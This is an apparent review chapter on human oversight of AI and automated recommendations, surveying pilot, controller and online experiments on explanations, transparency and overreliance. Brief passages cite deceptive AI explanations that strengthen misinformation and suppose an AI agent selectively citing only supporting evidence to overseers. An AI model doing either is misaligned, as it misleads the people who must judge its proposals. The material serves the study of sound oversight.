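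An independent test of the particular proposal does not have this weakness. The engineer could run the rollback on a copy of the network and see another team's service fail, without learning why the system proposed the rollback. This seriously weakens the conclusion that operators must have the system's reasons. They need some way to judge the case in front of them, and here a test would do that better than an explanation. Sterz and colleagues treat explanations as one aid among many. In their overview, making a system easier to understand improves only one of the four conditions, epistemic access, while training the overseer can help with all four.

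A recommendation may also be right for reasons that no operator could follow before the damage is done. Baum and colleagues accept that full automation may then be better, even if it leaves a responsibility gap, and say the same of decisions with very low stakes. They think such cases are few. In such cases, an approval step would make the engineer easy to blame without giving them a real chance to judge. An organisation might reasonably let the system reroute traffic immediately but still require approval for the rollback, which can wait.

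### When required approval protects a flawed system

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, raises a more basic objection to rules that require human oversight. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and argued that people cannot provide the oversight they require, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Officials feel safe adopting an algorithm because a human will review its output, and vendors and agencies can avoid answering for the harm it does. Green was still doubtful in February 2025, when Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quoted him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

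Explanations could make this problem worse. An approval with three sentences of reasons attached looks more like control than a click alone, even if the operator never read the reasons. Lumbroso similarly argues that any form with boxes for reasons becomes a formality once people fill in the boxes and nobody checks them.

Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing, which Lumbroso discusses, shows that having a human make the decision may guarantee little. A judge decided every case, but the rules let judges make many choices about whether to follow the score's recommendation without giving a written reason. Economists later found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same score. The study did not establish whether adopting the score had widened the gap, and Lumbroso notes that it cannot show whether requiring reasons would have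 narrowed the gap.

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight, under which an agency would need evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it. The best reply accepts most of his argument. Sterz and colleagues read the research as mixed, since operators have caught automated errors in some settings, and a regulator could use their four conditions to reject an overseer who is there only in name. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also accept that poor oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They define oversight as a deliberate activity within a larger safety system and judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

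They also spread the work over several layers. In the network example, the engineer on duty would refuse a bad rollback. A developer looking at months of records would notice that the system keeps deleting other teams' changes and fix it. If the developer did not fix it, a compliance officer could order the repair. The engineer therefore does not have to catch every fault, including patterns that no single prompt could reveal.

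The remaining disagreement is about timing. Green wants evidence that human oversight works before anyone relies on it, but an organisation that judges oversight by its results could run a flawed system for months before it had that evidence. Judging oversight by its results therefore answers Green only if the organisation first tests whether its operators refuse harmful proposals and still approve sound ones, given the explanations and time they will have in practice.

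## Simulator experiments with pilots, air traffic controllers and drone operators

In a simulator, researchers can plant a fault in a proposal and see whether a trained operator refuses it. Olson and Sarter did this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control clearances, and the automation needed the pilot's consent before it acted on a proposal. Every descent contained a different conflict, either over goals or over how the automation carried out the clearance.

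The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly poor at spotting faults in how the automation carried out a clearance, and most likely to miss these faults when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Both problems make extra actions hard to notice. A pilot who expects the aircraft to slow down will probably notice if it doesn't, but if it does, nothing prompts the pilot to look for side effects such as the deleted altitude limits in Olson's runway example.

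Pilots also say that under time pressure they are more willing to let automation act unless they veto it. The experiment suggests that requiring their consent protects them less in those conditions, but a veto would be little better, because a pilot who has not noticed a conflict has no reason to use it.

Every descent contained a conflict, so the experiment could measure only how often pilots approved bad proposals. The results cannot show whether time pressure made pilots worse at telling good proposals from bad ones or just more willing to approve proposals.

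### A recommendation that left out the traffic

Pilots have more options when they have to divert to another airport. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 airline pilots a tablet tool that compared nearby airports on weather, runways, fuel and flying time. Each pilot handled three emergencies in a flight simulator using one of four versions of the tool.

In the last emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and the system did not factor in traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information shown in the table of airports.

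| Version | Before the emergency | After the emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | A table of airports | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The table, up to three recommended airports, and highlights on criteria an airport failed or barely met | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | The table, with possible problems highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, but no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
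| Both | The table, with possible problems highlighted | Recommendations and highlights | 3 of 8 |

Only the group given recommendations alone differed significantly from the baseline group. Its pilots were six times as likely to overlook the traffic as the baseline pilots, but with eight pilots in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 39).

The explanation showed these pilots which criteria each airport met, and they could edit the criteria to see how the recommendations changed. Traffic was not among the criteria, so the explanation could be accurate without revealing the problem at Hanover. Two pilots in this group thought of the traffic, and both were among the three who set the recommendations aside and reasoned independently.

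Highlights could mislead pilots even without a recommendation. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots in the baseline group, who had no highlights, dismissed the runway's condition in a few words or did not mention it. Many of those who saw the red highlight found it hard to ignore, although they too thought the runway was fine.

Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to save more time than continuous support, but the recommendations did not. After an engine failure, all three aided groups decided faster than the baseline group, by 85 to 119 seconds on average. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, the group with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than the group with recommendations alone, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). Before any recommendation appeared, many pilots with both had used the highlights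 to choose Casablanca as the place to go in an urgent case, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who had only recommendations still had to check the suggestion.

In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 32 pilots wondered what exactly the system took into account, such as whether "fuel at destination" included the final reserve. Only three wondered why it had recommended a particular airport.

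### When controllers can see what the advice aims for

Like most diversions, many of the conflicts that air traffic controllers resolve have no single right answer. Two controllers may turn the same aircraft by different amounts because one prefers a wider gap. MAHALO, a European research project, tested how explanations work in such cases. Westin, Borst and colleagues report its experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Data errors reduced the sample for analysis to 18 Italians and 14 Swedes.

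The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand, each between two aircraft on course to meet at the same altitude. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that detected such conflicts and advised a new heading for one of the aircraft. The advice came from one of three models:

- A personal model imitated the controller's own earlier solutions.
- A group model imitated those of the controllers as a group.
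- An "optimal" model ignored their preferences and tried to keep the aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

The researchers crossed these with three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram with the unsafe headings in red. The highest also gave a written explanation, including how far apart the aircraft would be at their closest. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two traffic situations.

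The models were used to test strategic conformance, which is how closely a system's apparent way of solving a problem matches the operator's own. In an earlier project, 16 controllers accepted disguised replays of their own solutions more often and faster than other advice. MAHALO's results were less consistent. Swedish controllers rated the personal advice well in both situations, but in one situation the Italian controllers agreed more with the optimal advice. The Italians also changed the planned separation in the optimal advice by only 0.54 nautical miles on average, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice. Westin and colleagues suspect that the personal models did not represent the controllers well. Each model drew on six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had not solved the same conflict the same way every time.

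The level of explanation had no significant main effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, understanding, workload and response time. The researchers had expected fuller explanations to make controllers more favourable to the advice, but responses tended to be less favourable.

To find out why, the researchers looked at the optimal advice alone and split the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the advice's target. In one Italian situation with the fullest explanation, the median change to the planned separation was zero in the closer half and 2.57 nautical miles in the other half. In one Swedish situation, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 nautical miles. Controllers who could read the target could see when it differed from the separation they wanted, and they adjusted the heading accordingly.

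The evidence for this pattern is thin, though the pattern is plausible. The groups had seven or nine people each. With seven measures, three levels of explanation and four situations, there were 84 possible comparisons between the halves, and 11 were significant. Chance alone would produce about four. In one Italian situation with the least explanation, the controllers whose preferences were farther from the advice agreed with it more.

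Westin and colleagues argue that explanations should aim to help operators understand a proposal well enough to judge whether it suits the situation, rather than to win acceptance. A good explanation should make operators more willing to accept good advice and less willing to accept bad advice. In this task, whether advice is good depends partly on the controller, so the same explanation can properly lead one controller to accept a proposal and another to change it.

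This aim is sensible but hard to measure. When a controller widens the gap between two aircraft from seven miles to nine, the change might be good judgment or an unnecessary detour. The researchers included no faulty advice, so they could not test whether the explanations helped controllers catch it. The Italian controllers could also alter an advisory but not reject it outright.

Advice can narrow what controllers consider. The European Commission's CORDIS summary of the project, *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, reports that the system always turned one aircraft, while some controllers would rather turn both slightly. Comparing an advisory with their own plan also adds to controllers' work.

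### Three levels of transparency

Many experiments with uninhabited vehicles, which have no crew on board and may travel by air, land or water, use Chen and colleagues' three-level model of transparency from the first section. In the version that *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* sets out, the third level includes uncertainty:

| Level | What the display shows | Example for a search mission |
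|---|---|---|
| 1 | The automation's goals, intentions and proposed action | Send the ground vehicle, because staying hidden matters most |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the advice | It is harder to detect than the drone |
| 3 | The projected outcome and its uncertainty | It will arrive in 14 minutes, or 16 if the rain continues |

The model classifies what a display contains, but it does not predict that a third-level display will lead to better decisions than a first-level one. Bhaskara, who reviewed the research for Australia's defence science agency, noted that the highest level did not always produce the best outcome.

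In an influential early experiment, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) varied the transparency of a software agent that helped participants manage a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, counts it among the studies in which transparency improved both performance and the match between people's trust and the system's reliability.

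A later paper, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), shows in more detail where such a gain can come from. In its experiment, 131 students chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, on how much each of these counted, and on conditions such as rain along the route. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept its recommendation or take the other vehicle.

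In the low-transparency half of the experiment, the display showed only how much weight the adviser gave each consideration. In the other half, it also showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had included. If the adviser had left out rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful participant could catch the error. About half the participants also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident.

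The table gives the approval rates, sensitivity (d') and threshold (c), as in the first section. (The original uses the opposite sign for c.)

| Confidence shown | Transparency | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | d' | c | Time for correct decisions | Workload (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low | 28% | 85% | 1.79 | 0.23 | 11.9 s | 4.6 |
| No | High | 27% | 91% | 2.18 | 0.40 | 10.7 s | 4.3 |
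| Yes | Low | 28% | 87% | 1.83 | 0.27 | 11.4 s | 4.5 |
| Yes | High | 27% | 91% | 2.13 | 0.39 | 10.7 s | 4.2 |

With high transparency, participants were better at telling good advice from wrong advice, decided faster on the whole and found the work slightly easier. They accepted more good advice but about as much wrong advice as before, because they had also become more willing to agree with the adviser. The average figures for the group without confidence labels imply that the unsafe approval rate would have been about six percentage points lower if participants had kept their original threshold for agreeing.

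### Confidence labels

The confidence labels were accurate. The adviser was right on 90% of the missions labelled highly confident and 60% of those labelled somewhat confident. But showing the labels had no overall effect on accuracy, time or workload.

Participants did respond to the confidence labels. They accepted 91% of good advice and 36% of bad advice when it was labelled high-confidence, compared with 87% and 26% when it was labelled lower-confidence. The labels made them more willing to accept advice but did not significantly change their ability to tell good advice from bad. This greater willingness was partly reasonable, since high-confidence advice was less likely to be wrong. In each set of 100 missions, the adviser gave five wrong recommendations with high confidence and 20 with lower confidence. At those acceptance rates, participants would accept about two of the five and five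 of the 20, so most of the mistakes they accepted would carry the lower-confidence label.

Confidence ratings did not help in a ship-steering task either. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked students to steer a ship without colliding, using advice from an aid that was right in 28 of the 32 cases that needed a turn. Participants who saw the aid's confidence ratings complied with its advice no better and steered no more safely.

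In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students before the task which factors the aid considered. These students followed its advice more often than participants in an earlier experiment, and steered more safely as a result. The explanation may not account for all of the improvement, because the aid had also changed. The students had learned to pass behind the other ship, usually by turning right. The earlier aid did not take this rule into account, and participants followed 89% of its advice to turn right but only 63% of its advice to turn left. The new aid gave weight to the rule, so it behaved more as the students expected, which is a change in strategic conformance.

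### Letting operators choose, and leaving out the recommendation

People who agree too readily with a detailed display may not be studying the details. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) reasoned that participants might use the fuller display more carefully if they had to ask for it. They tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, using much the same vehicle task and an adviser that was right 80% of the time.

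Participants asked for the fuller display on only 41% of missions, although they lost no time or money by doing so. About a fifth of them never asked for it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions that looked difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Their decisions were no more accurate when they could choose than when the display was fixed at the low or high level of detail.

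The first experiment also produced a change that was almost entirely in threshold. When the researchers fixed the transparency level, the legitimate approval rate was 88% at low transparency and 92% at high transparency. Participants were more inclined to agree at the high level, but their discrimination did not improve. The reassuring explanation in the network example from the first section had the same effect.

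Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones on the same kind of task. On average, higher transparency helped participants tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, sped up their decisions, reduced their workload and increased their trust. It also made them more inclined to agree with recommendations. They approved more of the correct ones, but did not approve significantly fewer of the incorrect ones. This is the clearest simulator evidence on approval because it covers both approval rates across several experiments. However, all six experiments used nearly the same task, and at least the two new ones relied on students with a few hours' practice.

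Another option is to show the analysis without a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students three amounts of information about the vehicles, with a recommendation in only one half of the experiment. The students chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with a recommendation and 85% without one. After each choice, those who had received extra information also judged whether it was accurate. They were right on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. This difference is statistically significant and fits the idea that a recommendation discourages scrutiny, but it is very small, and smaller than the drop in correct choices when the recommendation was removed.

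Students were slowest to reach a correct decision when they saw only part of the extra information. They took 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 seconds when the display gave the system's final score for each vehicle, and 15.7 seconds when it also showed how the system had calculated the scores. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster decisions with the fullest display, compared with final scores alone, to its simple symbols. The fullest display may also have saved students some arithmetic, because those who saw only the final scores had to recalculate them to check them.

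### Why the reviews disagree

Researchers who have reviewed the wider evidence disagree about how much transparency helps. Pharmer and colleagues summarise two favourable reviews. In one, Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that transparency is generally helpful. In the other, Sargent and colleagues combined results statistically and found a large benefit to accuracy and a medium one to speed, along with greater dependence on the automation. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, could not conclude from ten comparable studies that transparency improves task performance on average.

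The two reviews reached different results partly because they combined different studies. According to Rajabiyazdi's slides, Sargent and colleagues included 81 studies covering several kinds of transparency, such as showing raw data, giving confidence ratings and explaining an algorithm in advance. Rajabiyazdi, Greg Jamieson and others found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and then compared only displays that differed in similar ways. This makes their average easier to interpret, but less precise because it covers only ten studies. Their failure to establish a benefit therefore doesn't rule one out.

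The verdicts also answer different questions. An average says whether transparency has helped across past studies. A designer wants to know whether it will help in the next system, and that depends on how much the effect varies. The usual formula for the likely range is:

range for a new study = average effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the uncertainty of the average, τ² measures how much the true effect differs between studies, and t is a multiplier of about 2.3 for ten studies. Effects are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Suppose ten studies gave an average of 0.4, with an SE of 0.1 and a τ of 0.4. The true average would almost certainly be positive, but the range for a new system would run from about −0.55 to 1.35, so its designer could not rule out that transparency would do harm.

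*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) tested transparency in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. According to Rajabiyazdi, operators' trust became better calibrated, but they performed worse as the automation grew more capable. In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning system. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that the students made better decisions when shown which measurements had counted most, the rules behind the prediction, or both.

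The choice of outcome also affects whether transparency appears to help. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, three quarters of the advice was good. Without confidence labels, overall accuracy rose from about 82% to 87% with high transparency, almost entirely because participants accepted more good advice. A review of accuracy alone would count this as a success, even though participants caught hardly any more mistakes. This cannot fully explain the favourable reviews, because Sargent and colleagues also found benefits when the automation failed.

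Some of the favourable evidence may reflect what researchers chose to publish. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for this or assessed the quality of the studies when presenting the analysis in 2023. Tatasciore and colleagues say they included their own disappointing experiments in the pooled analysis because leaving out such results would distort the average.

### Rare failures and years of routine

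Simulators let researchers test trained people on dangerous faults without endangering anyone, and compare their decisions with an answer fixed in advance. That answer may still prove unreliable. Zhang and colleagues expected pilots to resist diverting the heart-attack patient to Casablanca, because the four pilots they consulted beforehand had preferred Faro or Tenerife. In the experiment, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including all but one of those without AI support, so the scenario could not test how pilots respond to a recommendation they dislike.

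Simulator experiments also need advisers that fail often. The vehicle advisers were wrong on 17.5% to 25% of missions, which gave each participant enough bad advice to measure how they responded to it. If one proposal in 1,000 were harmful, only about one in seven participants would meet a harmful one in a session of 150 missions. But people who catch an error in every fifth proposal have much more reason to keep checking than someone who has approved hundreds of sound proposals in a row.

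Practice can also make explanations more useful. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants discriminated no better with high transparency than with low in their first 50 missions, but in the last 50, those with high transparency discriminated better. The two-and-a-half-hour session was too short to show whether experienced operators would gain still more or would stop reading the display, as some users of coding agents do with permission requests.

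Each pilot in the diversion study decided alone, whereas an airliner has two pilots who can challenge each other. One participant described holding back an opinion as captain so that the first officer would give an independent one. In the vehicle experiments, the students learned after every mission whether the advice had been right. An engineer approving a rollback may not get that feedback.

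## Laboratory experiments on explanations and reliance on AI advice

People can find a bad reason as convincing as a good one, so an explanation may lead them to approve a proposal whether or not it is sound. The simulator experiments gave some support to this worry, since fuller displays made people more inclined to agree with the automation. Laboratory experiments on AI advice test it on a larger scale, and in most of them people recruited online answer short questions with help from an AI system that is sometimes wrong.

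### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) began *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by pointing out a flaw in earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help. In each of them, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often, even an explanation they have not read, will raise their score.

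Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether a review was positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered multiple-choice logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, and unaided people in pilot tests scored within three percentage points of it. In the review tasks, participants earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

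Everyone who received advice saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that contributed most to the AI's answer. For the LSAT, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had adapted from a study guide. About 100 people saw each version.

On the beer reviews, participants who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, participants with an explanation accepted more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

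The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, explaining its answer raised participants' accuracy by about 5%. Most people working alone judged these reviews correctly, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Receiving feedback after every answer made this easier.

Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In a sample of comments about how people had used the AI, about 42% of those who had seen explanations said they used them, but only 5% said they used them to check its reasoning, and 9% said they used the highlighting to read faster. Participants were more likely to call the explanations useful when a person had chosen the highlighted passages, but their decisions were no more accurate.

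The comparison group saw a confidence score, so the experiment shows only that explanations added nothing to recommendations that already had one. Explanations might still add something to a recommendation shown without a score.

### Reasons with no content

If people can agree with an explanation without studying it, an empty one might work as well as an informative one. In a classic 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, an experimenter asked to go ahead of people queuing for a photocopier. When the experimenter had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, and 94% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

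The empty reason did not increase agreement when the favour was larger. With 20 pages to copy, 24% of people agreed when they heard either no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when they heard the real reason. Folkes's partial replication in 1985 also suggested that people listen to the content of a reason, since they complied less often when it was something the person asking could control.

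Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested contentless explanations in 2019, with 30 people and an AI prototype that recommended healthy food. People who read contentless explanations reported about as much trust as those who read real ones. Later results are mixed, according to the summary in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). In one experiment, contentless explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they increased trust only if people thought a human had written them. *Beyond Satisfaction* also describes a chess puzzle experiment in which people did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after contentless ones.

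Bad explanations can reduce people's trust in a system. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), random explanations reduced the trust that people reported in a classifier that was right 76% of the time. Explanations never increased reported trust, and none of them made people trust a classifier that was right only 3% of the time.

The 1978 photocopier result therefore holds only in part. An empty reason can increase trust or agreement, but people notice some nonsense, especially when the request is large or the system clearly performs badly. For an engineer, an empty reason may be riskiest when a rollback looks like the last five, because it resembles the small request to copy a few pages. A false reason may be worse than an empty one. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations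 could strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

People may skip an explanation because reading it is not worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that this is why explanations had failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. Checking an argument for an LSAT answer is hard work, much like answering the question, while most people can judge a beer review quickly without help, so the explanation saves little effort in either case.

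The researchers tested this with mazes, in five experiments with 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits. The AI named one and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted route did not measurably change how often people accepted a wrong exit on small and medium mazes, but it made them do so less often on the largest mazes, which take a long time to solve unaided. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, presumably because following them took so much effort. Fifteen people saw a version in which the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned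 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

The same trade-off can be written as an inequality. This is only an illustration, since Vasconcelos and colleagues did not use this formula:

inspect when p × d × L > c

Here p is the engineer's estimate of the chance that the proposal is wrong, and d is the chance that inspecting it would reveal the error. L is the loss avoided by catching the error, and c is the time or effort inspecting takes. Suppose a wrong rollback would take 60 minutes to repair, the engineer thinks the proposed rollback has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a five-minute inspection would catch half of all errors.

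| What the engineer sees | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Worth inspecting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal alone | 10% | 50% | 60 min | 3 min | 5 min | No |
| A short list of the settings the rollback would delete | 10% | 50% | 60 min | 3 min | 1 min | Yes |
| A fluent paragraph on why the rollback is right | 2% | 50% | 60 min | 0.6 min | 5 min | No |
| Both the list and the paragraph | 2% | 50% | 60 min | 0.6 min | 1 min | No |

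The list lowers c, which gives the engineer a reason to look. The paragraph lowers only p, so it makes the engineer less inclined to look elsewhere and offers nothing to check. In the last row, the paragraph cancels the benefit of the list. That would be fine if only 2% of such rollbacks were wrong, but if the true figure is still 10%, the engineer is skipping a worthwhile check.

The inequality also shows why the maze results may not carry over to other explanations. Every wrong route visibly crossed a wall, so d was close to one for anyone who traced the route. The pilots choosing a diversion airport also had an easy-to-read table, but it left out traffic, so they could not learn from it that Hanover would be crowded. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations, which real AI systems do not provide.

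L depends on who suffers the loss. If another team would have to spend the 60 minutes rebuilding the deleted configuration, the engineer may treat the loss as much smaller.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer carbohydrates. The AI found the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. The analysis covered 199 people.

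In two versions, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the other three, they had to answer the question themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. When the AI chose the wrong ingredient to remove, participants agreed with it 64% of the time if the advice appeared immediately and 48% of the time in the three slower versions.

The three slower versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with each of them than with no advice. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time in the slower versions, 8% with immediate advice, and 49% without the AI.

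Across all the meals, participants found the right ingredient about as often in the slower versions (57%) as with immediate advice (56%). Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply a drop from roughly 72% to 67%. Making people think first therefore prevented some overreliance but also caused some underreliance.

Users also liked the slower versions less, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the drop in overreliance. They rated the slower versions as significantly more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Ratings of trust and preference were also lower, but not significantly. Participants who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use it often, tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a designer who relies on a satisfaction survey could choose the wrong interface.

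The slower versions also helped some people more than others. Among people who said they enjoy demanding mental work, these versions raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% on meals where the AI gave bad advice. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

To decide first, the network engineer would record a diagnosis before seeing the system's. This takes time while the network is dropping packets, so it suits the rollback, which can wait, better than the urgent reroute.

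### Explanations written by language models

The AI systems in Bansal and colleagues' experiments could not explain their LSAT answers, so a person had to write the arguments. Language models now write fluent explanations by default. Newer experiments suggest that the main finding still holds.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 adults in the US. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Before answering each one, they read an answer from an AI system called Theta. This answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The researchers had generated the explanations with ChatGPT. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants got no feedback.

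Each answer in the table counts as a proposal. The last two columns give sensitivity (d') and threshold (c), calculated from the average rates using the formulas in the first section. Here, c is the threshold for rejecting an answer, not the cost of inspecting it.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 67% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
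| Explanation | 83% | 78% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 68% | 73% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 77% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The first two values of d' are negative because participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible.

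Explanations mostly made people more willing to agree with the AI. They raised c, which measures this willingness, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with or without sources, but had little effect on d', which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources mostly helped people make that distinction. People who saw sources without an explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers, and adding an explanation reversed most of that reduction. Explanations also made participants more confident and less curious. When a right answer came without sources, 71% of participants who saw no explanation wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who saw one.

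Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Some of this difference may come from other differences between people who check sources and people who don't. Participants spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a link and one minute when they did not.

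These links were unusually helpful for catching errors because they could contradict a wrong answer. The researchers took them from Perplexity, a separate AI search service, and found them generally accurate. An AI agent that selects evidence for its own proposal might link only to the log entries that support it. The engineer could then check the evidence quickly but would be unlikely to discover a mistake in the proposal.

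Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to this gap. More capable models will probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining errors harder to notice.

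In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to check factual claims. Those who read a language model's explanations were faster than those who used a search engine, and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often without making their decisions more accurate. An exploratory analysis found that much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. People also took longest with the most persuasive explanations, so taking more time did not mean they judged better.

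Some forms of explanation do help. Lumbroso describes a 2023 follow-up by Valerie Chen, Bansal and others in which showing people the features that had influenced the AI led them to accept right and wrong advice alike, while comparable examples, which they could use to reason about the case themselves, improved their decisions. In the network example, this would mean showing what happened after earlier rollbacks on similar routers.

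### The average effect of an explanation

A person given AI advice with an explanation may do better than a person working alone because of the advice, the explanation or both. The newest meta-analysis, Haag's (2026) *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI is short for explainable AI), compares explained advice with unaided decisions, using data from 4,589 participants, and with unexplained AI advice, using data from 7,706. Only the second comparison can help a designer decide whether to add an explanation to a proposal.

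Haag's earlier meta-analysis of studies using classification tasks, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), found that people performed better with explained AI advice, but that the explanations were not the main reason. The effect also varied with the studies' risk of bias. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found that people benefited from the AI's advice but gained nothing further from its explanations.

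*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviewed research on saliency maps, a common type of explanation that marks the parts of an image that most influenced an AI system. It found that results depended strongly on the AI's accuracy, while features of the explanations had "surprisingly little impact".

Even when the average effect is close to zero, an explanation may make people more likely to approve both sound and harmful proposals, as with the beer reviews. Like the averages from the transparency experiments, this average also doesn't show whether a particular explanation, such as the list of deleted settings, would help the network engineer.

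### From short online tasks to trained operators

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. In the typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Operators have training, local knowledge and a reason to care about the result, and may see the same system's proposals for years.

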